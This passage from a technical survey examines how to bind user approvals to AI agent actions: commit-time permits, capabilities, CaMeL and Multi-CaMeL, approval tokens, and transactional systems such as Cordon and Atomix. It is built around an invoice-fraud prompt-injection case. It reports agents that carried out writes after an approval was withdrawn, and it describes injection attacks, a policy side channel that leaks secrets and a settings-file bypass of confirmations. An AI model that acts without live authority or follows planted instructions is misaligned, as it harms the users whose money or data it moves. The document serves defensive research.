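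Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation, closely related to the approval tokens used in capability systems. The approval service checks the justification and issues the reservation as a short-lived permit that specifies the exact effect, the resource's version, an expiry time and a number that is never repeated. The resource service uses up the permit in the same step as the write, so no one can use it to pay a different account or to pay the same one twice.

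The price is a short period in which the user can no longer withdraw. If a permit lasts for a time τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common time, the effect can occur up to

τ + 2ε

after the approval service issues the permit, even if the user withdraws the approval a moment after that. With a ten-second permit and clocks accurate to 0.1 seconds, the limit is 10.2 seconds.

Permits that expire sooner reduce the risk of acting on an approval that no longer holds, but they may expire before a busy system can use them. On a desktop computer with 16 workers sharing one client process, almost no request finished within 100 milliseconds. On cloud machines, where each worker had its own process, over 95 per cent did when the requests concerned different resources. For a withdrawal to take effect immediately, either the approval service would need to be able to cancel permits, or both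 services would need to coordinate the commit.

Commit-time authorization thus handles both versions of Case 5. If the user withdraws the approval, the grant is no longer live. If Birch's record changes, the premise no longer holds, as long as the policy lists the record as a premise. A withdrawal can still come too late if the approval service has already issued a permit. The bank also has to cooperate, because if it accepts payment orders without conditions or permits, the harness can only check just before sending the order. That leaves a small gap like the browser agent's.

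### How agents behave when they lose an approval

An agent might notice by itself that an approval has lapsed. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on simulated services. Each model had instructions to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact that it depended on. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a factual notice, or could use a tool to look up the current status. The table shows how many runs completed the task without authority when only the model could prevent it.

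| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available | Used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

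Fable has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked the others. The first column partly reflects an impossible task, since no tool could have revealed the change in 22 of the 36 silent runs. An ordinary read would have revealed it in the other 14, but GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead without authority in 8 of those 14 and Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice. In 12 of its 15 failures, Qwen had sent the write together with the preparatory step, before the notice could arrive. A status tool helped much less than a notice, except with GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model that regularly used it. Even a model that always uses the tool can miss a withdrawal that comes after its last status call, so the check at commit is still needed.

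Ordinary benchmarks don't record this kind of failure. Santos-Grueiro modified three tasks from τ-bench, a well-known test of agents that talk to customers and update a shop's database. In each modified task, the customer gave an approval and then withdrew it immediately before the agent's first change to the database. Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet each completed all three tasks without authority, and the official scorer gave full credit every time because it checks only the final state of the database.

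Coding agents produced the same result. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and then tried to publish the code to a production system after the system's owner had silently withdrawn permission. All 12 publications went through when the release service checked only that the code and target were unchanged, and all the code passed its tests. None went through when the service also checked the permission as part of the publication. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agent instead published to a test system for which it had separate permission, as its instructions suggested.

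By default, the versions of the widely used agent frameworks LangChain and OpenHands that Santos-Grueiro examined don't reread the approval or the outside facts when they run an approved call. In LangChain, the reviewer sees the state from when the model made its request and approves later, and the call then runs without another check. In tests where the facts changed before the approval, all 28 writes went through. An added check stopped all 28 in matched runs.

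### Seventeen product flaws

Santos-Grueiro also collected 17 security advisories about approvals in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors had fixed all the reported flaws. In five of the advisories, something changed after the user gave approval. In one, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In another, a folder the user had approved became a link to a different folder.

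In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running an approved command with different arguments or on a different machine. Santos-Grueiro assigned the flaws to these groups, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw, so the numbers are weak evidence of how common each kind is across products.

The vendors' own labels largely match this division. Vendors assigned *CWE-367*, the TOCTOU entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, to four of the five flaws that involve a change and to none of the other 12. The definition, which the University of Bamberg's *CWE-367* page reproduces, requires that the resource can change after the check "in a way that invalidates the results of the check".

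### Where the analogy stops

The same definition separates Case 5 from the other Birch cases.

| Case | Authorized when the user spoke? | Authorized at commit? | Change in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | None |
| 2 | No | No | None |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | None |
| 5 | Yes | No | Approval withdrawn or record changed |

In Cases 1 and 2, the fraudulent email had shaped the agent's plan before the user typed "thanks" or "yes, go ahead". The email, the plan and the account number do not change between that message and commit. If the system wrongly took the message as permission for the plan, a second check on the same basis will make the same mistake, even immediately before the payment.

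Commit-time authorization forbids these payments in principle. Santos-Grueiro notes that an effect that never had a valid justification can break the rule even if nothing changes over time. But the guarantee assumes that whoever issues grants does so honestly and correctly. That assumption is reasonable when the user clicks a button on an approval screen, but in a conversation something has to turn "yes, go ahead" into a signed grant for a particular payment. If the model does this after reading the email, an untrusted component is issuing the grants. If ordinary code does it by attaching any "yes" to whichever call is waiting, the code signs a statement that the user approved an account they never saw, and all the later checks succeed.

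The guarantee also assumes that the policy lists every relevant fact. The machine-checked proofs explicitly leave out the agent's intent, and they don't cover how an attacker's email came to influence the plan.

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) provides evidence that outdated approvals and planted instructions are separate problems. Shu's system issues a single-use token for an exact action and checks at commit that the permission behind it still holds. In a test with simulated changes after approval, it blocked all 4,403 actions that had become invalid and allowed all 5,899 that were still valid. In 2,847 AgentDojo runs with planted instructions, however, attacks succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time both with and without the check. Nothing changed after approval in those runs, so there were no invalidated permissions for the check to detect. Shu's definition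 of an invalid commit does not consider whether the model's original plan was desirable.

On a broader set of 2,560 attacks, 25 per cent still got through. Shu found that the failures involved facts the system did not track, including provenance.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reviews 39 papers and reaches a similar division. Rashidi traces TOCTOU faults to authorization that systems have "checked once and trusted forever", and prompt injection to the lack of a boundary between content and instructions. Checking authorization again addresses only the first cause.

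Exact binding stops part of Case 2. Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, a grant covers an effect only if it names the whole effect. If the harness builds the grant from the text it showed the user, the grant names Birch and 4,200 euros but no account. It therefore does not cover a transfer to the new account, and the payment fails. Some of the 12 advisories without a change closely resemble this case. Cursor showed users a command but hid its arguments, and an approval message in OpenClaw left out some arguments.

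The vendors fixed both flaws by displaying the arguments. The same fix would make the Birch agent display the new account number, which would turn Case 2 into Case 3. If the user still says "yes", the grant specifies the whole payment, every condition holds and the fraudster gets the money. Exact binding prevents an attacker from exploiting details that the user could not see, but it does not protect the user when they see and approve the full details of a plan that the attacker has shaped.

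A developer could also add the comparison with the supplier records, like that of Seip and colleagues, as a premise. This would block the fraudulent payment in Cases 1 to 4 if the records were correct. But it would work just as well if the harness applied it when the agent first proposed the payment, so its value has little to do with timing.

The analogy extends to some injections that arrive after the user approves an action. Suppose the user approves a payment to Birch's genuine account, and the agent then reads the fraudulent email and replaces the account number. The user's approval was valid, but the effect changed afterwards. Santos-Grueiro's definition counts this as a loss of authority over time, just like a change in the record, and the binding check at commit would refuse the payment. In delayed execution, the agent reads the email first, and the user's apparent approval comes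 in the next turn.

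## Capabilities that tie permission to a named object

In Case 2, the agent combines the user's permission to pay with an account number from an email. A capability prevents this because a single token contains both the permission and the name of the object. An agent that holds a capability to pay Birch's genuine account cannot use it to pay anyone else, whatever the agent has read.

### The confused deputy

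Norm Hardy explained the idea in 1988 with a story about a compiler at the computing company Tymshare. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to files in a system directory, because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. When a user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records with debugging output.

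The user had no permission to write to that file, and the compiler had permission only so that it could keep statistics. But the operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write there, not on whose behalf it was writing. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy.

With capabilities, the user would give the compiler a token for the output file instead of its name. A user who cannot write to the billing file has no token for it and so cannot pass one on. The compiler would use the user's token for the debugging output and its own token for the statistics, and would not have to work out whose authority applied.

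A payment agent with general access to a firm's bank account is in the same position as the compiler. The new account number in the fraudulent email serves as a name, and the agent supplies the permission. If the payment tool accepted only capabilities, the number alone would not authorize a payment. Somebody would have to issue a capability for the new account before the agent could pay it. This leaves open who may issue it and on what evidence.

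### Attenuation, expiry and single use

The holder of a capability can derive a weaker one from it, which capability designers call attenuation. If R(c) is the set of actions that a capability c permits, and c′ derives from c, then

R(c′) ⊆ R(c)

A user who may pay any supplier up to 5,000 euros could give the agent a capability for one payment of 4,200 euros to Birch's genuine account, valid until Friday. If the agent hands the task to a second agent, it can pass on no more than that permission. Expiry and single use serve the same purposes as in the permits for commit-time authorization. Enforcing single use requires a record of used tokens, because anyone who holds a token can copy it.

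Attenuation, or narrowing an agent's permissions, achieves little if the agent can use its remaining permissions to widen them again. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) discusses such a flaw in Copilot's agent mode in the VS Code editor. The agent asked the user before running terminal commands, but it could write files in the project folder without asking. One of those files held a setting that turned off every confirmation. Since version 1.104, the agent has asked before editing settings files.

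### Permission from the user's own selection

In 2012, Franziska Roesner and colleagues proposed user-driven access control, a way to issue capabilities by inferring permission from something the user does anyway, instead of asking in a separate dialog. With a file picker, for example, an app without access to the disk asks the operating system to show the user's photos and receives only the photo the user selects. Roesner and colleagues extended the principle to resources such as the camera and the user's location. The operating system draws the button for each resource and prevents apps from covering it or faking a click.

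The Birch harness could similarly list the unpaid invoices with a button next to each. Clicking a button would both identify the invoice and permit its payment, and the harness would issue a single-use capability for the payee, amount and account in that row. This would rule out Case 1, since saying "thanks" would not issue a capability. It would not prevent the fraud in Case 3, where the row would show the fraudulent account and the user would select it.

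People often use agents so they can type a request instead of working through lists. A typed "yes" gives permission without naming an object, so the system has to identify the object from the conversation.

### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, applies some of these ideas to language agents. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe it, CaMeL handles a request in five steps:

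1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It does not see any untrusted content.
2. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the results in variables.
3. If the program needs a detail from free text, a quarantined model with no tools reads the text and returns a value in a set format, such as an account number.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value computed from others inherits their tags.
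5. Before each tool call, a policy, which is an ordinary Python function, examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

If the user asks the agent to pay the Birch invoice in the mailbox, the program might look like this:

```
email = search_mailbox("Birch invoice")
bill = quarantined_reader(email, "amount and account number")
send_payment("Birch", bill.amount, bill.account)
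```

An instruction in the email cannot add a fourth line, because the planning model finishes before the agent opens the email. But a fraudulent email can still supply the account number, and only a policy can stop that. *PlanGuard* (2026), a defence that also keeps its planner away from outside content, has the same problem. Given "Pay the bill in the email", its planner can confirm that the user expects a payment but has no account number to check against the one in the call.

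CaMeL's tags, which it calls capabilities, work more like integrity labels. They are only inputs to a policy check, whereas a capability in Hardy's sense itself grants the permission.

The policies also cause much of CaMeL's loss in task completion. Garby and colleagues report that turning them on halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. They also found that the code around the interpreter can leak information because it reruns a plan after a policy has blocked it. Whether a policy blocks a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the rest.

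CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a model of every path the program could take, then tests rules such as

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every step of every path", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount derives from untrusted content. The three-line program breaks this rule, so CaMeLoT would reject it before the program searches the mailbox, then describe the offending path to the planning model. The model could rewrite the program to take the account from the supplier records. The amount is harder to fix because it appears only in the invoice, which comes from outside the firm. Under this rule, the agent could pay an emailed invoice only if the user supplied or endorsed the amount.

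CaMeLoT can also require one step to precede another. In one example, an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident response team approves. This check verifies that the program includes an approval step, but not what the team sees at that step.

### When one agent's output becomes another's request

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) planted an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack. The coordinating agent never read the instruction, but it inserted the summary into its message to the agent that handles notifications. That agent's planning model took the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

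The proposed remedy, Multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into a written instruction that may not depend on any tool output and a set of variables that the receiving planner can refer to by name but cannot read. The interpreter enforces the split and keeps the variables' tags.

On average across five models, each tested on 949 attack cases, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with separate CaMeL agents and none with Multi-CaMeL. All these tests ran without policies. They show that attackers could not add steps to a plan, but they do not cover attacks that put a fraudulent account number into a legitimate payment step.

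On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before it received any data.

### "Pay the second one"

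Suppose the Birch agent lists three unpaid invoices and the user replies "pay the second one". The planning model has to write a program for this message without reading the email text in the list.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) calls a message referential when a correct response depends on something in the assistant's earlier output. Hiding that output breaks the reference. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used a model to classify messages from real chat logs and found that 36.4 per cent of those in multi-turn conversations could stand alone. The rest relied on earlier messages, though sometimes only the user's own. In one conversation, a user who had asked for references wrote "The second one is not working." These were ordinary chats, and the proportion may differ when people use agents with tools.

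Showing the planner the whole conversation would restore the reference but remove the protection. The proof in Peters-Gill and colleagues' paper includes a closely related case, in which one agent calls a second agent, receives a result that contains untrusted data, and calls the second agent again with an instruction that depends on that result. The untrusted data has then entered the second agent's trusted input. They warn that an agent which keeps its history between calls should not include such results in a later call. None of the benchmarks for CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL includes a reply from the user.

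The user can also carry untrusted data across turns. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, note that CaMeL trusts the user's prompt but does not check whether the agent's replies repeat injected text. If the user copied an account number from a reply into a later prompt, CaMeL would therefore treat the number as coming from the user.

A harness could preserve the reference by storing each proposal as a record, as suggested for forked conversations, and making Multi-CaMeL's variables persist across turns. The planner would get an opaque handle for each record, a name that reveals nothing about its contents. The planner's input would list the three payment proposals displayed in the last reply as `proposal_1` to `proposal_3`, and the planner would write a program that pays `proposal_2`. The interpreter would fill in the values, with their tags, when it made the call.

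The handles have to refer to the exact values the user saw, in the same order. If the harness searched the mailbox again in the second turn, a new email could change which invoice came second.

If the user says "pay the Birch one", the planner cannot match the name because it cannot read the payees. A quarantined model could choose the handle instead. Because the list is fixed, a hostile email could cause the wrong choice but could not add a payment at that stage. But a fraudulent invoice may already be on the list, so the harness should show the user the chosen invoice.

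| Case | What the handle settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner sees only "thanks" and some handles, so planted text cannot make it plan a payment | Nothing |
| 2 | "Yes, go ahead" refers to the proposal in the last reply | Whether the approval covers an account number that the reply left out |
| 3 | "Yes" refers to a proposal whose account number the user saw | Whether the approval endorses a number from an unverified email |

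In Case 2, careless use of handles would let the fraud succeed. The handle refers to the entire record, so "yes" plus the handle forms a complete payment order that includes the hidden account number. The harness therefore has to limit the approval to the fields it displayed.

Extending Gemini's same-turn restriction to the rest of the conversation would avoid having to interpret a later message. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when the agent first reads untrusted content, permanently revoking every tool an injection could call is enough. The proof assumes a trusted planner and a model that obeys injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance, and it does not cover a model whose timing depends on a secret. In a variant that *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* calls a session fence, the tools return when a new session starts.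 The Birch user would then have to open a new conversation to pay anything, and "the second one" would have nothing to refer to there.

### Zero completed tasks on AgentDyn

A plan written in advance is also poorly suited to tasks that change as the agent works. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, involving shopping, GitHub and everyday chores. Each task also includes helpful third-party instructions, such as a checkout page's request that the customer log in.

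CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main results, whether or not there was an attack. The table compares its results without an attack to those of two defences that let the agent adapt. Progent updates the agent's tool permissions during the task, and DRIFT makes an initial plan but can approve departures from it.

| Tasks completed (%) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
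|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 10.0 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 25.0 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 11.7 |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL either, but it completed no tasks, so this is little evidence of its security. SecAlign, which relies on training alone, completed 55.0 per cent of the tasks, and 9.0 per cent of attacks on it succeeded.

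Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's result to its fixed program, and the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues observed support this. Still, zero probably overstates the design's weakness, because a program can contain branches, so a capable planner could allow for a login page before meeting one. The models in the table are also old by late 2026 standards. Setup matters too, since Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add each tool's output format to the tool's description before CaMeL performed reasonably. Nobody seems to have repeated the measurement. *AutoDojo* (2026) quotes the zeros but did not rerun CaMeL, because that would have required extensive policies for each environment.

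AgentDyn also prevents agents from recovering by asking the user. Agents often stopped to ask for confirmation when something unexpected happened, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. In ordinary use, a CaMeL agent could report the login page and write a new plan from the user's reply. Handles could help the planner interpret that reply, but AgentDyn can't test this because it has no second turn.

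### Two ways to bind an approval

Once the user has approved an action, the harness has to make sure that the approval works only for that action. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes checking whether each part of a tool call has a legitimate source. The same author's commit-time authorization instead checks whether an approval still holds.

The harness treats any argument that can change a tool call's effect as protected, including the recipient and the approval status. Untrusted content can fill a protected argument only through a typed release, in which trusted code validates one value for one named argument. For example, a file path from an error log may fill the "file path" argument but cannot determine the command. The word "approved" in an email cannot fill the approval status. The agent can still quote untrusted text in a comment, where the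 text has no authority, but it counts as untrusted again if another agent reads it.

The harness then writes an exact description of the action, the manifest m, and admits the action only if three conditions hold:

Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m)

Fields(m) requires every protected argument to have a valid source. Effects(m) requires an authorization for the exact result of any content that the tool interprets, such as a change to a program's code. Invoke(m) requires a single-use capability for this call, with an expiry time and a budget. The harness marks the capability as used before the tool runs, so a retry request in an email cannot cause a second payment.

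In 400 coding tasks, the agent finished 231 safely and took no unauthorized action. Of the other 169, 73 failed because the harness could not parse the model's output, 61 because the action's effect was not authorized, and 35 because the agent did the task badly. In one adversarial test, the models proposed an unauthorized argument in 196 of 300 cases, and the check had to stop them.

Someone has to write the policies, and in Santos-Grueiro's audit this meant classifying 149 arguments across 24 tools. The audit initially found 18 problems, such as approvals written in ordinary prose and validators that accepted too much. The guarantee also assumes that the recorded approvals are correct, so in Case 2 the harness would still need another way to decide what "yes, go ahead" approved.

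Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, proposes a simpler mechanism, the Approval Token, which binds an approval to seven fields:

token = HMAC_k(user, agent, session, tool, SHA-256(arguments), scope, expiry)

HMAC produces a code that nobody can compute without the secret key k, and SHA-256 condenses the arguments into a short fingerprint. The harness computes the code when the user approves and again before a call runs. If any field has changed, the codes differ and the harness refuses the call.

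Wang ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without the token in scenarios where it might exceed an approval, and obtained 19 or 20 valid runs per scenario. Wang then replayed the recorded calls through the token check.

| How the action exceeded the approval | Without the token (%) | With the token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A second agent used the main agent's approval | 94.7 | 0 |
| A new session used an approval from an earlier one | 100 | 0 |
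| An approved command read a file outside its scope | 100 | 100 |
| An approved command changed more than its text stated | 45 | 40 |

The token stopped calls from the wrong agent or session because those fields no longer matched. It did not help when the command matched its approval but did more than the user expected. In the last scenario, the user had approved an exact command that saves selected changes to a code repository. A script already in the repository first added every changed file, without changing the command text. The token blocked only one run of this scenario, in which the approved command had a second command attached.

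The "arguments" field is also weaker than it sounds. The approvals in these tests were standing rules, and some covered any command that matched a pattern, so the token stored a fingerprint of the rule instead of the arguments in a particular call.

The session result depends on an artificial setup, because Claude Code's standing rules do not record a session and Wang had to invent an earlier one for the token to compare. Reuse in a new session also may not exceed the approval, since a user who chooses "always allow" may well mean future sessions too. In six further live runs, the token blocked every attempt by a second agent or a new session, but Wang did not test whether it would allow legitimate delegation. The agent could also have read the file that held the secret key.

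Suppose a payment tool takes a supplier's name and looks up the account itself. If someone changes the account in Birch's record after the approval, the tool's arguments stay the same, so an Approval Token remains valid. Santos-Grueiro's capability authorizes the exact effect, which would include the account, so it would no longer match. The agent could also pay the same invoice twice before the token expires, because none of the token's seven fields counts uses, while the capability works only once. But the token needs far less work for each tool.

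### Permission without understanding

A valid capability proves that somebody issued it, but not that the user understood what it permits. Wang makes this objection to the Approval Token. Even if the harness binds every field perfectly, a misleading approval screen can lead someone to approve an action they do not understand, and the token will then authorize that action. A capability for the payment in Case 3 would also be fully valid, although the screen in that case is accurate.

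Its defenders can reply that a capability limits the damage even when the user is deceived. If an agent has general access to a bank account holding 60,000 euros, a successful attack could take all of it. If the agent has only a single-use capability for the payment in Case 3, the firm loses 4,200 euros, and the fraudster has to deceive the user again to get more. For a capability that allows n payments of at most a euros each, the loss L satisfies

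L ≤ n × a

The earlier standing permission, for 20 payments of up to 5,000 euros each, limits the total to 100,000 euros, which offers little protection by itself. Its restriction to accounts in the supplier records offers more, because the firm may be able to recover a mistaken payment from a real supplier.

Tying permission to a named object is a weaker safeguard when a single action can do all the harm. A capability to send one email to one address still lets the agent attach the firm's entire customer list, unless the capability also fixes the email's contents.

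## Transactions that hold effects back until they are validated

A capability covers one tool call at a time, but harm can come from several calls that each look acceptable. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarizes them and posts the summary to a team's Slack channel. Each step is routine, but together they can expose the key. When operations only make sense as a group, databases have long held back the results until the whole group has succeeded. Several designs from 2026 apply this method to agents.

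### Transactions and isolation

A transfer between two accounts at the same bank is a simple transaction, because both of its operations must take effect or neither:

```
subtract 4,200 from the firm's account
add 4,200 to Birch's account
```

If the second operation fails, the transaction aborts and the database undoes the first. If both succeed, the transaction commits.

Isolation concerns transactions that run at the same time. Suppose the firm has 5,000 euros and two payments start together:

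```
A: reads a balance of 5,000 and pays 4,200
B: reads a balance of 5,000 and pays 3,000
```

The firm can afford either payment but not both. Serializability, the strictest standard of isolation, requires a result that the transactions could have produced by running one after the other. Whichever payment ran second would fail because too little money would be left.

In a dirty read, one transaction reads a value that another has written but not yet committed:

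```
A: changes Birch's account number but has not committed
B: reads the new number and prepares a payment
```

If A then aborts, the new number was never officially in the database. B has to abort too, as does anything that relied on B. This is a cascading abort:

```
A: aborts
B: aborts because it used A's number
```

A database can prevent such problems with locks, which make other transactions wait. Optimistic validation avoids the wait. The transaction does its work without locks and checks at the end that what it read is still current:

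```
B: reads Birch's record at version 7 and prepares a payment
B: pays only if the record is still at version 7
```

This suits agents, because a user may take hours to reply and a firm can't lock a supplier's record for that long.

### Unverified email as uncommitted data

Building a plan on an unverified email resembles a dirty read. The Birch agent reads the new account number before anyone has confirmed it and uses it to prepare a payment. If someone then discovers that the email is fraudulent, the agent should discard the email and everything derived from it, as in a cascading abort.

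In Case 2, the user's "yes, go ahead" resembles a commit issued by someone who cannot see what the transaction read. Database users rarely inspect every value either, but unlike the Birch user, they can rely on the database to keep uncommitted data out of their transactions.

The analogy between uncommitted data and an unconfirmed claim in an email is incomplete. A database records whether a transaction commits or aborts, but an email has no such outcome. The mail server stores it as an ordinary message, so normal isolation rules would let the agent read it. An agent system therefore needs its own rule for when an outside claim counts as confirmed, such as requiring a match with the supplier records or a phone call to Birch.

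### Case 2 as one transaction across two turns

Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, sits between the model and its tools. It applies local changes, such as file edits, to a shadow copy that only the current task can see. Outward actions, such as messages and payments, wait in an outbox. Cordon also records lineage, meaning which earlier results each new result, change or action derives from. At the end it makes a single decision about the whole transaction T:

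valid(T, C_t), where C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t)

I_t is the user's intent at time t, A_t is the agent's authority, and P_t is the system's policy. If the transaction is valid, Cordon makes the local changes permanent and releases the contents of the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

A transaction can span several turns if they serve the same task. Case 2 could then run like this:

| Step | What the system records or holds | What it releases |
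|---|---|---|
| The agent searches the mailbox | The genuine invoice and the fraudulent email | Nothing |
| The agent prepares the payment | A payment to the new account, linked to both sources | Nothing |
| The agent proposes the payment | The proposal as the user sees it, without the account number | The reply |
| The user says "yes, go ahead" | Approval to pay Birch 4,200 euros | Nothing |
| The system validates the transaction | A mismatch, because the approval names no account | Nothing |

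As with commit-time authorization, this outcome depends on the harness building the approval from the text it displayed instead of attaching the "yes" to the waiting payment. Cordon limits each approval to one transaction, action, destination and time window, but something still has to interpret the reply.

Lineage alone would not stop the payment. Cordon's information-flow rules forbid sending secrets to unauthorized destinations and using untrusted inputs to justify sensitive local changes. The Birch payment involves neither, so the operator would have to add a policy against taking payment destinations from email.

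It is also unclear whether the two turns belong to one transaction. In Cordon's model, a new task or a change in the agent's authority starts a new transaction. The Birch user first asked for a summary and then approved a payment, so the "yes" arguably starts a new transaction. If the lineage does not carry over, the system loses the record that the account number came from an email. Gemini's same-turn restriction had a similar gap.

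Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The risks were writing to sensitive files (directly or through a command), leaking secrets (directly or in altered form), and deleting many files at once. Without a defence, the harmful effect went through every time. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 and detected another 5 only afterwards, while Cordon intercepted all 45. The rules that Cordon enforces also define what counts as a violation in tests of this kind, so the perfect score mainly shows that Cordon enforces its own rules. None of the workflows involved a planted plan that the user approved in a later turn.

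With Cordon, the average task took 31.4 seconds when an approver accepted every request, compared with 25.6 seconds without Cordon, because the agent had to wait for approval. When the approver refused risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because agents stopped sooner. Cordon did not noticeably affect ordinary work. The agent completed 90.0 per cent of a set of τ-bench tasks with it and 87.5 per cent without it.

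### Compensation and effects that cannot be undone

Some tasks take too long, or involve too many outside services, to run as a single database transaction. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, in which each step takes effect immediately but has a compensating step in case a later one fails:

```
reserve a hotel: if a later step fails, cancel the reservation
charge a deposit: if a later step fails, refund it
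```

To undo a saga, the system runs its compensating steps in reverse order. This works for a reservation, but a follow-up email cannot erase what the recipient learned from the first. Sagas are also designed for accidents, where the other party usually cooperates. In the Birch fraud, the other party is the thief, so the firm could recover the money only if a bank stopped or reversed the transfer.

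Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore treat effects differently depending on whether the system can undo or delay them.

| Class of effect | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | The tool runs immediately | Atomix runs the compensating step |
| Bufferable | Change to a local file | Atomix stores the change | Atomix discards the change |
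| Irreversible | Email or bank transfer | Atomix holds the call and reports it as queued | Atomix cancels the call |

Reversible effects are visible to outsiders before the transaction commits. A hotel sees a reservation that may disappear a minute later, and Atomix cannot stop the hotel from acting on it.

Atomix also has to know when earlier work has finished. It numbers operations in order, and for each resource, such as a supplier record, it keeps a frontier showing how far work on that resource has progressed. A transaction T can commit only if

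frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T reads or changes

where e(T) is the highest number among T's operations. If something T read has changed in the meantime, T aborts and tries again. A payment to Birch would therefore wait for an earlier update to Birch's record to finish, then start over if the update had changed what the agent read. This could be awkward for a transaction that spans two turns. If the user goes to lunch before replying, other work on the same record may have to wait until the transaction times out.

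Mohammadi and colleagues tested irreversible effects by having agents prepare 500 emails that the system should then have cancelled, for reasons such as a failed tool, outdated information or a timeout.

| Method | Emails sent despite cancellation |
|---|---|
| No transaction | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Restore an earlier state and try again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with email in the wrong class | 300 |

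Two other methods also sent none, but they needed about 30 and 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching test where the system should have sent them.

Atomix also helped agents recover from failures. When 30 per cent of tool calls failed in τ-bench's shopping tasks, agents with Atomix completed 57 per cent of tasks without leaving errors behind, compared with 7 per cent for sagas. Restoring an earlier state did about as well as Atomix, at 53 per cent. Atomix added only about 7 microseconds to each step.

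These results depend on correct descriptions of the tools. In a separate test, misclassifying effects let 17 of 200 irreversible effects through. Atomix also cannot guarantee that two irreversible effects happen together. If the bank makes a payment but the email confirming it keeps failing, Atomix can only record what happened.

Atomix cancelled each of the 500 emails after receiving a signal to cancel. It would receive no such signal in Case 2, where the tools work, the records stay the same and the user says "yes", so it would release the payment.

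### Checking the inputs behind a plan

Ordinary serializability covers what a transaction does in the database, but not the documents, policies and approvals that led the agent to propose it. He and Yu (2026), in *When AI Agents Commit*, extend the idea to these inputs. Their strict rule, cognitive serializability, requires a single moment at which everything the system showed the model is still true:

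current(i) = seen(i) for every input i

The system must then keep the inputs from changing until the effect is permanent. It must also check more than a document's text. For example, a supplier's certificate may be unchanged even though its issuer has replaced it, so the system must confirm that the certificate is still current.

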